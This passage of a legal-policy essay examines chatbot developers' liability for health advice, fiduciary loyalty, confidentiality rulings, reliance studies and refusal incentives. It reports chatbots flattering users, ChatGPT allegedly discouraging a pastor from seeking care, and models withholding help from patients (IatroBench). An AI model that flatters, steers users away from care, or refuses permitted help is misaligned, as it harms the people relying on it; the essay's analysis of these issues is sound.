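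That is a good argument for judging the developer by the answer. But a nurse who gives careless advice has done something wrong, while a chatbot may give a bad answer even when everyone involved took every reasonable precaution. Making the developer pay even then would be strict liability, and those who treat the chatbot as a product at least call it that. The choice matters more in England than in the European Union, because the taskforce thinks English strict liability probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

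A compromise would use both standards. The patient would first have to show that a competent doctor would not have given the chatbot's answer. The developer would then have to show that it had taken reasonable care in designing and testing the system for such questions. The patient would not have to reconstruct the developer's work from outside, which Walters failed to do in his libel case, and a careful developer would not have to pay for every mistake. Nor would a chatbot have to answer every question. A competent doctor who doesn't know how well a patient's kidneys work asks her, or sends her to someone who can find out, and a chatbot can do both.

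The professional standard may change. The taskforce suggests that professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. If doctors come to use AI routinely to check drug interactions, a developer could hardly argue that its chatbot should be held to a lower standard.

### Does free speech protect advice given only in words?

Lawyers and talk therapists work mostly in words, so a law that requires a licence for their advice restricts speech. In *Lowe*, three justices would have decided the case on First Amendment grounds. Justice White wrote that someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment on the client's behalf is practising a profession, which the state may license. Without that personal connection, he thought, a licensing law counts as a restriction on speech and must satisfy the First Amendment.

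The Supreme Court has since become more protective of what professionals say. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law about centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The law required licensed centres to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed ones to disclose that they had no licence. The Court ruled five to four for the centres and refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. It accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, and gave malpractice law as an example.

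In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which bars counsellors from trying to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Chiles, eight to one. It held that the law, as applied to her conversations, restricted speech because of its viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it much more strictly.

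These decisions strengthen a developer's defence against claims like Nippon's, which depend on the lack of a licence. If a state cannot easily control what a licensed counsellor says to a client, a developer can argue that the state needs a good reason to bar an unlicensed program from discussing the same subject. But *Chiles* did not strike down licensing in general. Colorado's law allowed counsellors to express one view but not the other, whereas a rule that only lawyers may advise clients applies whatever the advice is.

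The decisions protect a developer much less when an injured patient sues it for negligence. She wants compensation because one answer fell below a professional standard and hurt her, not an order that stops chatbots from discussing verapamil. *NIFLA* treated malpractice claims of that kind as a traditional form of regulation. If a developer replied that the tradition does not cover it because it belongs to no profession, it would be claiming that being less qualified than a doctor gives it more freedom to give careless medical advice.

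Free speech should matter more where competent professionals disagree than where a drug's label settles the answer. If a user sued over a chatbot's advice about a disputed treatment, a court that found the advice below the professional standard might in effect be enforcing most professionals' view, which is close to what Colorado did to Chiles. Malpractice law partly avoids this by accepting any approach that a respectable body of practitioners supports, and courts should give chatbot developers the same latitude.

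## The case for a duty of loyalty

Competent advice can still be disloyal. For example, a drug's maker might pay a chatbot's developer to have the chatbot recommend the drug to patients. If many competent doctors would choose the same drug, a patient could not show that the advice fell below a professional standard, but on the fiduciary view the developer owes her loyalty as well as competence.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the usual reason for a duty of loyalty. A patient cannot tell whether she needs the treatment her doctor recommends, so a doctor who owed her no loyalty could sell her useless operations. Fiduciary law therefore forbids advisers to profit at a client's expense without the client's consent.

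The duty of loyalty applies even when the advice turns out well, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment succeeds. Nobody can reliably tell afterwards how much her own interest influenced her.

### Information fiduciaries

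The idea that technology companies owe their users loyalty is older than ChatGPT. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online businesses as "information fiduciaries" and developed the theory in a lecture on privacy and free speech (Balkin, 2015). People depend on companies that collect their data and use it to predict and influence what they do. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) argues that these companies should owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, and should make sure that anyone they share the data with owes users the same duties.

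In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, the best-known attack on this proposal, Khan and Pozen feared that it would make people complacent about the power of large platforms. In a post introducing a symposium on the article, they argue that Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. Advertisers are Facebook's only paying customers, so it has little reason to put users first. They add that Facebook provides access to a network rather than expert judgment, and that most of its users don't know what they have agreed to.

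Balkin replied that the proposal is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders but would still transform existing business models. He also said it should accompany competition law, not replace it. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch explains why the duties need not clash. The company would owe the new duty to users, while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders, and directors may pursue profit only within the law. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to the clients they advise on investments, although their directors answer to shareholders.

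Tuch seems right about the law, but his answer does not remove the worry about incentives. A company that makes its money from advertisers will try to get away with as little loyalty as it can, and "loyalty" is vague enough to make that easy.

Khan and Pozen's objections are weaker against chatbots than against Facebook. Many chatbot users pay a subscription, so the developer has a commercial reason to please them. A chatbot that tells a patient how much verapamil to take also gives her the individual judgment that Khan and Pozen found missing from a social network.

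### When a developer becomes a fiduciary

Lange, a philosopher, proposes fiduciary duties for a narrower group of companies than Balkin does. A trustee is always a fiduciary, but other relationships become fiduciary because of how the parties behave. Lange thinks this can happen between a developer and a user, but only if the developer has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on that. A developer can do this by building an assistant that expresses concern for people and invites them to depend on it. Lange thinks the developer's terms of service cannot cancel the undertaking.

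Lange judges the strength of the undertaking by what the assistant is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long the developer means people to keep using it. The developer owes fiduciary duties only if the undertaking is strong enough to cross a threshold. It then owes all four, although satisfying them takes more for a companion app than for an office assistant. Lange believes an ordinary general-purpose assistant crosses the threshold once someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and let it accumulate personal details. A stranger's single question about Paxlovid presumably would not be enough.

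The four duties are loyalty, care, candour and good faith:

- Loyalty forbids a developer to put its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's. It may still make a profit.
- Care requires informed decisions, and so includes a duty to find out. If a developer could detect users' delusions worsening over weeks of conversation and does not look, it is in breach even if it could not have prevented the harm.
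- Candour requires a developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and whenever it changes the assistant in a way that matters to them.
- Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may change an assistant that people have come to rely on.

In Lange's example of bad faith, a developer decides that users would be better off if its assistant argued with them more. It announces the change in advance, gives its reasons, and goes ahead even though it expects to lose business. The developer has been loyal, careful and candid, but Lange says it has still broken its duty, because users never authorised it to decide how they should use the assistant.

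When a developer changes a chatbot because of its own view of what is good for the user, Lange wants a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that leaves the choice to the user. He exempts changes that the law requires or that protect children and third parties. This still seems too strict. If a developer learns that its chatbot agrees too readily with people who want to stop their medication, it should make the chatbot push back, and the duty of care would presumably require that. If users could turn the warnings off, those most likely to do so would be the ones who need them.

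A friendly manner is also doubtful evidence of a fiduciary undertaking. A good shop assistant is attentive too, but she isn't a trustee. The case is stronger for a chatbot that remembers what a user has confided over months, but a court would probably want firmer evidence, such as an advertisement promising that the chatbot works only for its user.

Erickson similarly bases the duty on the fact that developers design chatbots to seem human and behave like advisers. He concentrates on what the user sees. A fiduciary chatbot would admit uncertainty and gently challenge bad ideas. It could still answer a question about vaping, with a warning about the risks, because an adviser isn't a moral authority. Lange would instead change how the company works, by separating the staff responsible for keeping users engaged from those who decide how the assistant treats them, having outsiders review the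 assistant's training, and recording the reasons for each decision.

Erickson and Lange differ most over disclosure. Erickson would have a chatbot state a conflict of interest at the top of its message. If payday lenders had funded the developer, the chatbot would mention it when a user asked about small-business loans. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, could remind users who asked about Musk that he owns it. If a conflict was bad enough, the chatbot could decline to answer. Lange does not think disclosure can fix conflicts that are part of how the company makes money. A notice about payday lenders is useful because the borrower can look elsewhere. But a notice that the whole system tends to favour its owner, like other general disclaimers, leaves her unsure which answers to distrust.

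### Advertisements, engagement and flattery

Lange borrows a rule from fiduciary law for dealing with conflicts. The fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgment, and if that is impossible too, she must give up the activity that causes it.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. A fiduciary could probably carry advertisements on those terms if someone outside the company could check that it kept its promise. The fiduciary would also have to avoid using what people confide against them, for example by showing an advertisement for a high-interest loan to someone who had just described her debts.

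Commissions are harder to separate from advice, because the developer earns money when the user follows a recommendation. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered checkout inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. This may suit a buyer in a hurry, but it also favours sales that earn OpenAI a fee. A fiduciary would have to disclose the fee next to the recommendation and stop using checkout as a ranking factor unless the user had asked for it.

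Engagement creates a conflict of interest that users cannot see. Lange argues it is worse than a financial adviser's commission, which is at least separate from her advice. A developer may train the model on signals of what keeps people coming back, and current methods struggle to remove that influence afterwards. If retention shapes the training and the developer cannot neutralise its effect, Lange's rule requires the developer to stop. Erickson says today's chatbots are designed to maximise engagement, while OpenAI said in its January announcement that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Outside reviewers with access to the training process could settle that disagreement, and a fiduciary would have to give them that access.

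A developer that measures whether users come back is not necessarily disloyal, since people also return to a good doctor. Lange accepts that optimising for signals that track users' benefit creates no conflict. The developer's loyalty is tested when what keeps users coming back differs from what benefits them. For example, a chatbot could tell a worried patient to call her pharmacist, which would end the conversation, or offer to discuss her symptoms, which would prolong it.

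Flattery can arise without any commercial motive, because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters tend to reward agreement. Lange therefore treats relying on such ratings as a failure of care at first. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the developer knows about the flattery and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025 and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. By Lange's test, releasing the update looks careless, but keeping it because it was popular would have been disloyal.

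A warning at sign-up that the chatbot tends to flatter would not meet the requirement of candour either. Lange expects users to forget the warning or to assume that it doesn't apply to the answer they are reading. The chatbot has to tell the patient, in the conversation itself, that her plan to halve her verapamil is a bad one.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Doctors and lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, with some exceptions. Privilege is a separate protection that prevents a court from forcing them to reveal certain communications. A chatbot company could promise confidentiality by contract, but it cannot create a privilege.

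In *United States v. Heppner*, the first American ruling on the question, Judge Rakoff (2026) allowed prosecutors to read documents that a defendant had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers had not told him to, and agents seized about 31 of the resulting documents when they searched his home. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner had not consulted it to obtain legal advice, which it disclaims giving. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic had informed users in its February 2025 privacy policy that it collected their conversations, trained Claude on them, and might disclose personal data in connection with disputes, even without a subpoena.

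Rakoff added that privilege depends on a relationship with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties, and that no such relationship "exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform like Claude. This counts against the fiduciary view, but he was ruling on privilege, not on whether Anthropic may exploit its users. His remark also concerns the user's relationship with the chatbot, while Lange places the fiduciary duty on the developer.

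Civil courts have given more protection to users who were preparing for lawsuits. The work-product doctrine shields material prepared for litigation from disclosure to the other side. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, count four civil decisions, from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York, holding that people do not lose this protection by using a chatbot. In the New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the entire ChatGPT account of a defendant who had no lawyer. Justice Fischer quashed the subpoena and wrote that people may reasonably expect "some privacy and confidentiality" from these tools. Gregg and Clinton (2026), in *AI Discovery After Heppner*, think it is still uncertain how courts will treat people who have lawyers, though the Texas decision protected one such person.

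These decisions would not help the patient who asked about Paxlovid, because she was not preparing a lawsuit. The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases, according to *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026). Users who have no part in a dispute can also be affected. National Law Review reports a ruling that OpenAI would probably have to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case.

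A fiduciary duty of confidentiality would stop a company from volunteering a user's conversations, which Anthropic's policy allowed, but the company could still obey a court order. Balkin thinks the duty would also require the government to get a warrant, because people reasonably expect a fiduciary not to betray them. A warrant requirement would not have helped Heppner, since the agents who searched his home had one.

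Confidentiality can also conflict with other people's safety. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to keep her chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Corley ordered most of them made public and ruled that OpenAI had not shown the U.S. federal law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

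A fiduciary's duty of confidentiality would not necessarily have excused OpenAI's silence. Many American states require or allow therapists to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone. But a therapist makes that decision about a patient she knows. A company that scans millions of conversations for threats will also report novelists and people who are only venting, and users who fear being reported may stop confiding in it.

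### Can a company be loyal to everyone?

Rakoff cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use one AI platform every week. According to *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, critics of loyalty duties say that duties modelled on personal relationships are too vague and will not work on that scale. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

Suppose a landlord and his tenant both ask the same chatbot how to win their dispute over a broken boiler. A lawyer could not represent both. If loyalty meant doing everything possible for each user, the chatbot's developer could not avoid breaking its duty to one of them.

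But much of the duty of loyalty consists of prohibitions, which a company can obey for any number of people at once. It can refuse to let landlords' associations pay it to tilt its answers, and it can decline to use what the tenant confided when it answers the landlord. Neither requires it to take sides as a lawyer would. The landlord and tenant should not expect that, and a developer that advertised its assistant as "on your side" would be promising more than it could deliver.

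Users' interests can conflict even when the users are not in a dispute with each other. A chatbot that warns more often about drug interactions protects a patient on verapamil but may frighten another patient out of taking Paxlovid in time. Training on one person's conversations may improve the answers everyone else gets. Trustees have long faced similar choices, for example between a widow who needs income now and children who will inherit what is left. The law requires trustees to consider all beneficiaries fairly and take nothing for themselves, but not to give each beneficiary the best possible result.

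That standard would be workable for a developer, but it gives each user less than the word "loyalty" suggests. The patient could object if the developer set the level of warnings to please a drug company, but not merely because a different level would have suited her better. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) observes that legislators who impose such a duty must also decide how strong to make it. For a general-purpose chatbot, a ban on self-dealing and on misusing confidences is much easier to defend than a duty to pursue each user's best interests.

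## Do people rely on chatbot answers as they rely on an advisor?

People often act on what a chatbot tells them about their health, but surveys suggest that many of them also see a doctor. Experiments suggest, however, that people are bad at telling a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

Most of the competing views depend on reliance. Negligent misrepresentation and Lange's fiduciary duties both require reasonable reliance, while the publisher view is easier to defend if people treat a chatbot's answer as one search result among several. Researchers can measure whether people believe and follow the answers, but a survey can't settle whether people should, because that is partly a judgment about who should bear the risk.

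### How many people ask, and what they do next

The health research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. In the previous year, 32% had asked an AI chatbot about their physical or mental health, while 68% had used a search engine and 80% had asked a health professional. When KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults in May, 29% said they used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

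A reference book could have answered many of the questions. In the first poll, 27% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions, and 19% to understand a test result or diagnosis. But 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. The chatbot is most like an adviser in that decision, because a reassuring answer can keep the patient from seeing a professional who might correct it.

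Among people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest did not necessarily rely on the chatbot too much, since someone with a mild cold may be right to stay at home. About a fifth of people who asked AI about health gave the cost of care as a major reason, and about as many said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. A chatbot may be the only adviser these people have. Others seem to prefer a chatbot to a doctor. PBS (2026) describes a woman in Texas who asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections.

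Ayo-Ajibola, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,406 adults for *Characterizing the Adoption and Experiences of Users of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Health Information*, and 517 of them had used ChatGPT for health information. Etkin and Joralemon cite the survey as showing that nearly a third of those users changed their medications because of what ChatGPT told them, but it supports this less well than it seems to, because the paper describes the result in two ways. A table labels the answer that 31% of users chose "Self-medication/changed medication", while the text says the same 160 people asked a doctor for a new or different prescription, in which case they still had the benefit of the doctor's judgment.

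About two-thirds of the users also said they had shown ChatGPT's information to a doctor. That share may not be typical. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 people, 78% had not discussed such information with a health professional.

The 2,406 adults were an unusual group too. They had volunteered to take part in medical research, they answered in the summer of 2023, and only 11% of those invited completed the survey. Of the ChatGPT users, 15% said they had cancelled an appointment because of what they read, and 20% said they had refused tests or medicines. Another survey, *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, found that 11.6% of 2,460 people had put off or cancelled care because of AI advice. A third of its respondents were students and 29% worked in technology, so the figure for the general public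 could be quite different.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. They may have done so because the advice was sensible, so this does not show that they would have followed bad advice.

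### Good answers and bad ones

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people react to bad advice. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. They used four doctors' ratings to class 56% of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate and the rest as inaccurate. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so that rate is out of date, but people may still react to bad answers in the same way.

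In the first of three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 people rated the trustworthiness of answers on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85, accurate AI answers 4.26 and inaccurate AI answers 4.06. Participants also said they would be about as likely to follow an inaccurate AI answer as a doctor's.

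The doctors were not at their best in this comparison. Their replies averaged 47 words, and one doctor, asked whether medical marijuana interacts with two blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker, spent most of the reply correcting the patient's description of what a pacemaker does. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, so their own health was not at stake.

Etkin and Joralemon use this research to argue that patients can't reliably tell AI advice from a physician's. But people who use ChatGPT know they aren't writing to a doctor. The third experiment is closer to their situation, because the researchers told 100 people, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall, though people trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

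People rated the inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, which is the result that matters most for a duty of care. Yet in KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false, as were 69% of those who used a chatbot at least monthly.

Patients usually can't judge a doctor's advice either, which is one reason the law holds doctors to a professional standard. A defender of the publisher view could reply that the mushroom pickers lost their case even though they couldn't judge their encyclopedia. But their situation differed from a patient's because nobody had looked at their mushrooms and told them what to eat.

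### When the chatbot knows and the patient doesn't

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that a chatbot can have the right answer without its user benefiting from it. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used internet search or what they already knew.

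| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answers. Users were therefore not simply obeying the chatbot, but they did not choose well among its suggestions either. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 38.7%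 of those users listed, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

These failures are relevant to whether a chatbot's developer should have a publisher's duties or an adviser's, because only an adviser can be at fault for not asking questions. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Bean says that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. A court that agreed would give developers something like a doctor's duty to take a patient's history.

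The participants used these models in 2024, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, which may be better at prompting users for missing details. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether their users would do better too. They had reason to doubt it, because when they replaced the human participants with language models simulating patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. A developer that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could badly overestimate how safe it is.

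A more recent test, of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, measured the system's recommendations but not what people did with them. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the system recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to how researchers set up the test.

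### Does personal information increase reliance?

The professional-adviser view treats an answer as advice partly because it uses facts about the asker. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people rely more on such answers. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some people, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For others, it received a summary of a long survey they had filled in. For the control group, it had no information about them.

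At the end, everyone looked for new uses for a household item, and the chatbot made some impossible suggestions. People with a personalized chatbot accepted no more of these than the control group did, though those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The instructions to personalize may explain this, since the chatbots with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day.

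Repeated use seemed to matter more. Over the five days, all three groups became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, and by the end people were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends or experts. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of discussing relationships every day. If the same thing happens with medical advice, a duty that depended only on whether an answer used personal facts would not cover people who rely on a chatbot out of habit. Lange's emphasis on months of use would cover them better.

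### Do notices change what people do?

Developers often respond to claims of reliance by saying they warned users not to rely on the answers. Such warnings helped OpenAI win in *Walters*, but the court in *Hardin* thought a jury should consider how patients would have understood them.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. MacCarthy uses this result in his argument about car brakes. It is easy to misread because the researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, and did not count advice to consult a doctor. An answer that told a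 patient to call her prescriber before combining Paxlovid with verapamil would therefore count as having no disclaimer, even though that advice would protect her much better than a statement that the model is an AI.

The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even that model added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. The researchers sent their questions through the programmers' interface, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's website.

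The disappearance of disclaimers matters only if they used to change what people did, and there is little evidence on whether they did. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about medicine, finance and AI. Some had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for paragraphs that had no disclaimer, so these ratings may not mean much. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

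The experiment was small, and it measured opinions, not behaviour. A developer could run a much better one by showing different notices to different users and asking them later whether they had checked the answer or called a doctor. A developer that has never tested its notice has a weak basis for saying it protects anyone.

### The pastor and the terms of service

The lawsuit by Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, shows how a chatbot's later answers can undermine an earlier warning. Winters, who sued in a California state court according to Law360, had asked ChatGPT about recurrent dizziness and unstable blood pressure. MDLinx reports that ChatGPT allegedly used his earlier questions about religion to assure him that he would recover.

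ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. The suit alleges that in later conversations ChatGPT dropped this advice, recommended specific drug regimens, and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. When he said his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT allegedly replied that most people wouldn't understand recalibrating his nervous system at home.

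OpenAI replies that under its terms of service, people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. Better models may protect future users, but they don't answer a claim about the older model that Winters used. The terms are also a weak answer if Winters's account is true, because the company's own product would have repeatedly given him specific advice about his symptoms despite the general rule in its contract.

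OpenAI's better argument is that a jury could find Winters partly to blame for waiting, since ChatGPT, his friends and his family had all told him to get medical care. A jury made that finding about Robert Cottam in the CVS case. Winters can answer that ChatGPT talked him out of listening to his friends and family. People may trust an adviser who knows their history over their own family, but they don't usually trust a search result that much.

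### Compared with a book, a search engine or a doctor

Someone who uses a book or a search engine normally has to decide which information applies to her and what to do about it, whereas someone who relies on an adviser supplies the facts and lets the adviser draw the conclusion. People use chatbots in both ways. In KFF's first poll, 41% of people who used AI for health questions had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, which an encyclopedia can't take into account. Only 18% said a major reason for using AI was that they thought it as reliable as a health care provider, though 65% gave this as at least a minor reason. A court that assumed everyone uses chatbots in the same way would be wrong about either the many people who only look up a condition or those who upload their test results and ask what to do next.

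A direct comparison would give people the same advice, some of it wrong, from a chatbot, a web page and a doctor, then record who checked it and who acted on it. None of these experiments does all of that. Bean and colleagues came close to comparing chatbots with search engines, but they measured whether people reached the right answer, not how much people relied on the source. Shekar and colleagues compared AI with doctors but left out web pages, and they recorded only what participants said they would do.

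People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to what influences them. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, yet AI was equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the same research found that people seldom adopted AI advice that came with bad reasons. This gives people some protection against badly argued advice, but little against a plausible explanation for a false claim about verapamil.

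Etkin and Joralemon suggest that chatbots also differ from websites in that patients tend to resist when a doctor corrects advice they drew out of a chatbot themselves. That would be strong evidence that people rely on chatbots as advisers, but Etkin and Joralemon cite no study for it.

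## Would stricter duties make answers safer or only scarcer?

If developers have to pay for harmful answers, supporters of stricter duties expect them to spend money on improving the answers, while opponents expect them to make their chatbots refuse. The result depends largely on what a refusal costs the developer. American law rarely makes anyone pay for declining to help, so refusing is a cheap way for a developer to avoid lawsuits.

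### When refusing is free

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The numbers in this example are invented. A serious injury costs $100,000. One wrong answer in 100 causes such an injury, so a wrong answer costs users $1,000 on average. One right answer in 5,000 prevents such an injury, so a right answer is worth $20 on average. The developer earns one cent per answer.

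If p is the share of answers that are wrong, an answer brings users an average benefit of $20 × (1 − p) and an average cost of $1,000 × p. The two are equal when p is 20/1,020, or one in 51. A chatbot that errs less often than that helps its users on balance.

Suppose the developer must pay for every injury its answers cause but pays nothing when it refuses to answer. Each answer earns it $0.01, and each wrong answer costs it $1,000 on average, so it refuses once more than one answer in 100,000 is wrong. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, a million answers would prevent about 200 injuries and cause ten, but the developer would lose money by giving them.

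The result changes if the developer must also pay for refusals where a right answer would have prevented an injury. Each refusal then costs the developer $20 × (1 − p) on average, or a tenth of that if only one victim in ten can prove the case.

| What the developer pays for | It refuses when more than this share of answers is wrong |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful answers and a tenth of harmful refusals | about 1 in 500 |
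| Harmful answers and all harmful refusals | about 1 in 51 |

The top row exaggerates the problem because refusals also annoy customers. If each refusal cost the developer $2 in lost subscriptions, the developer would tolerate about one error in 500 answers, even without any liability for refusing. It would also answer more often if few injured users sued.

The bottom row has a different weakness. If one answer in 100 is wrong, the developer loses about $10 by answering and $20 by refusing, so its best choice is to stop offering the service unless it can charge users much more. A duty to pay for every harmful refusal could therefore make answers scarcer, even though it was meant to prevent that.

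### What careful refusal would look like

Negligence law offers a way to make answers safer without making them scarcer, because a developer pays only if it failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. Under the Hand formula, which the Utah judge used in the case about Google's walking directions, a precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

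Suppose a wrong answer does $1,000 in harm, a right one provides $20 in help, and one answer in 100 is wrong. If a database check costing half a cent would halve that error rate, it would prevent an average of $5 in harm per question, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Refusing to answer is also a precaution, and it would prevent $10 in harm, but due care does not require it because its burden includes $19.80 in lost help. If three answers in 100 were wrong, refusing would prevent $30 in harm and lose only $19.40 in help, so the developer ought to refuse. A court that applied the formula perfectly would require refusal when more than one answer in 51 was wrong, which is the same threshold users would choose.

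A developer that buys the check keeps half a cent per answer and owes nothing for the errors that remain, so it has a reason to answer. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, where he defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm, though most of the benefit goes to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft merely because it had released a model that teaches well.

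However, the developer in the example would lose its entire half-cent margin if courts wrongly blamed it for one in every 1,000 of the remaining injuries. A cautious company might therefore refuse to answer even under a rule that never requires it to refuse.

### What IatroBench measured

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether chatbots already withhold useful medical help. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 clinical scenarios in which safety rules and helpfulness were likely to conflict, including 22 matched pairs in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same case. He ran each scenario ten times on each of six models: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

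In one scenario, a patient is running out of a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can be deadly to stop suddenly. Her psychiatrist has retired, her GP won't prescribe the drug, and her next appointment is six weeks away. Opus gave a doctor asking about the case a schedule for reducing the dose, but told the patient to seek professional help.

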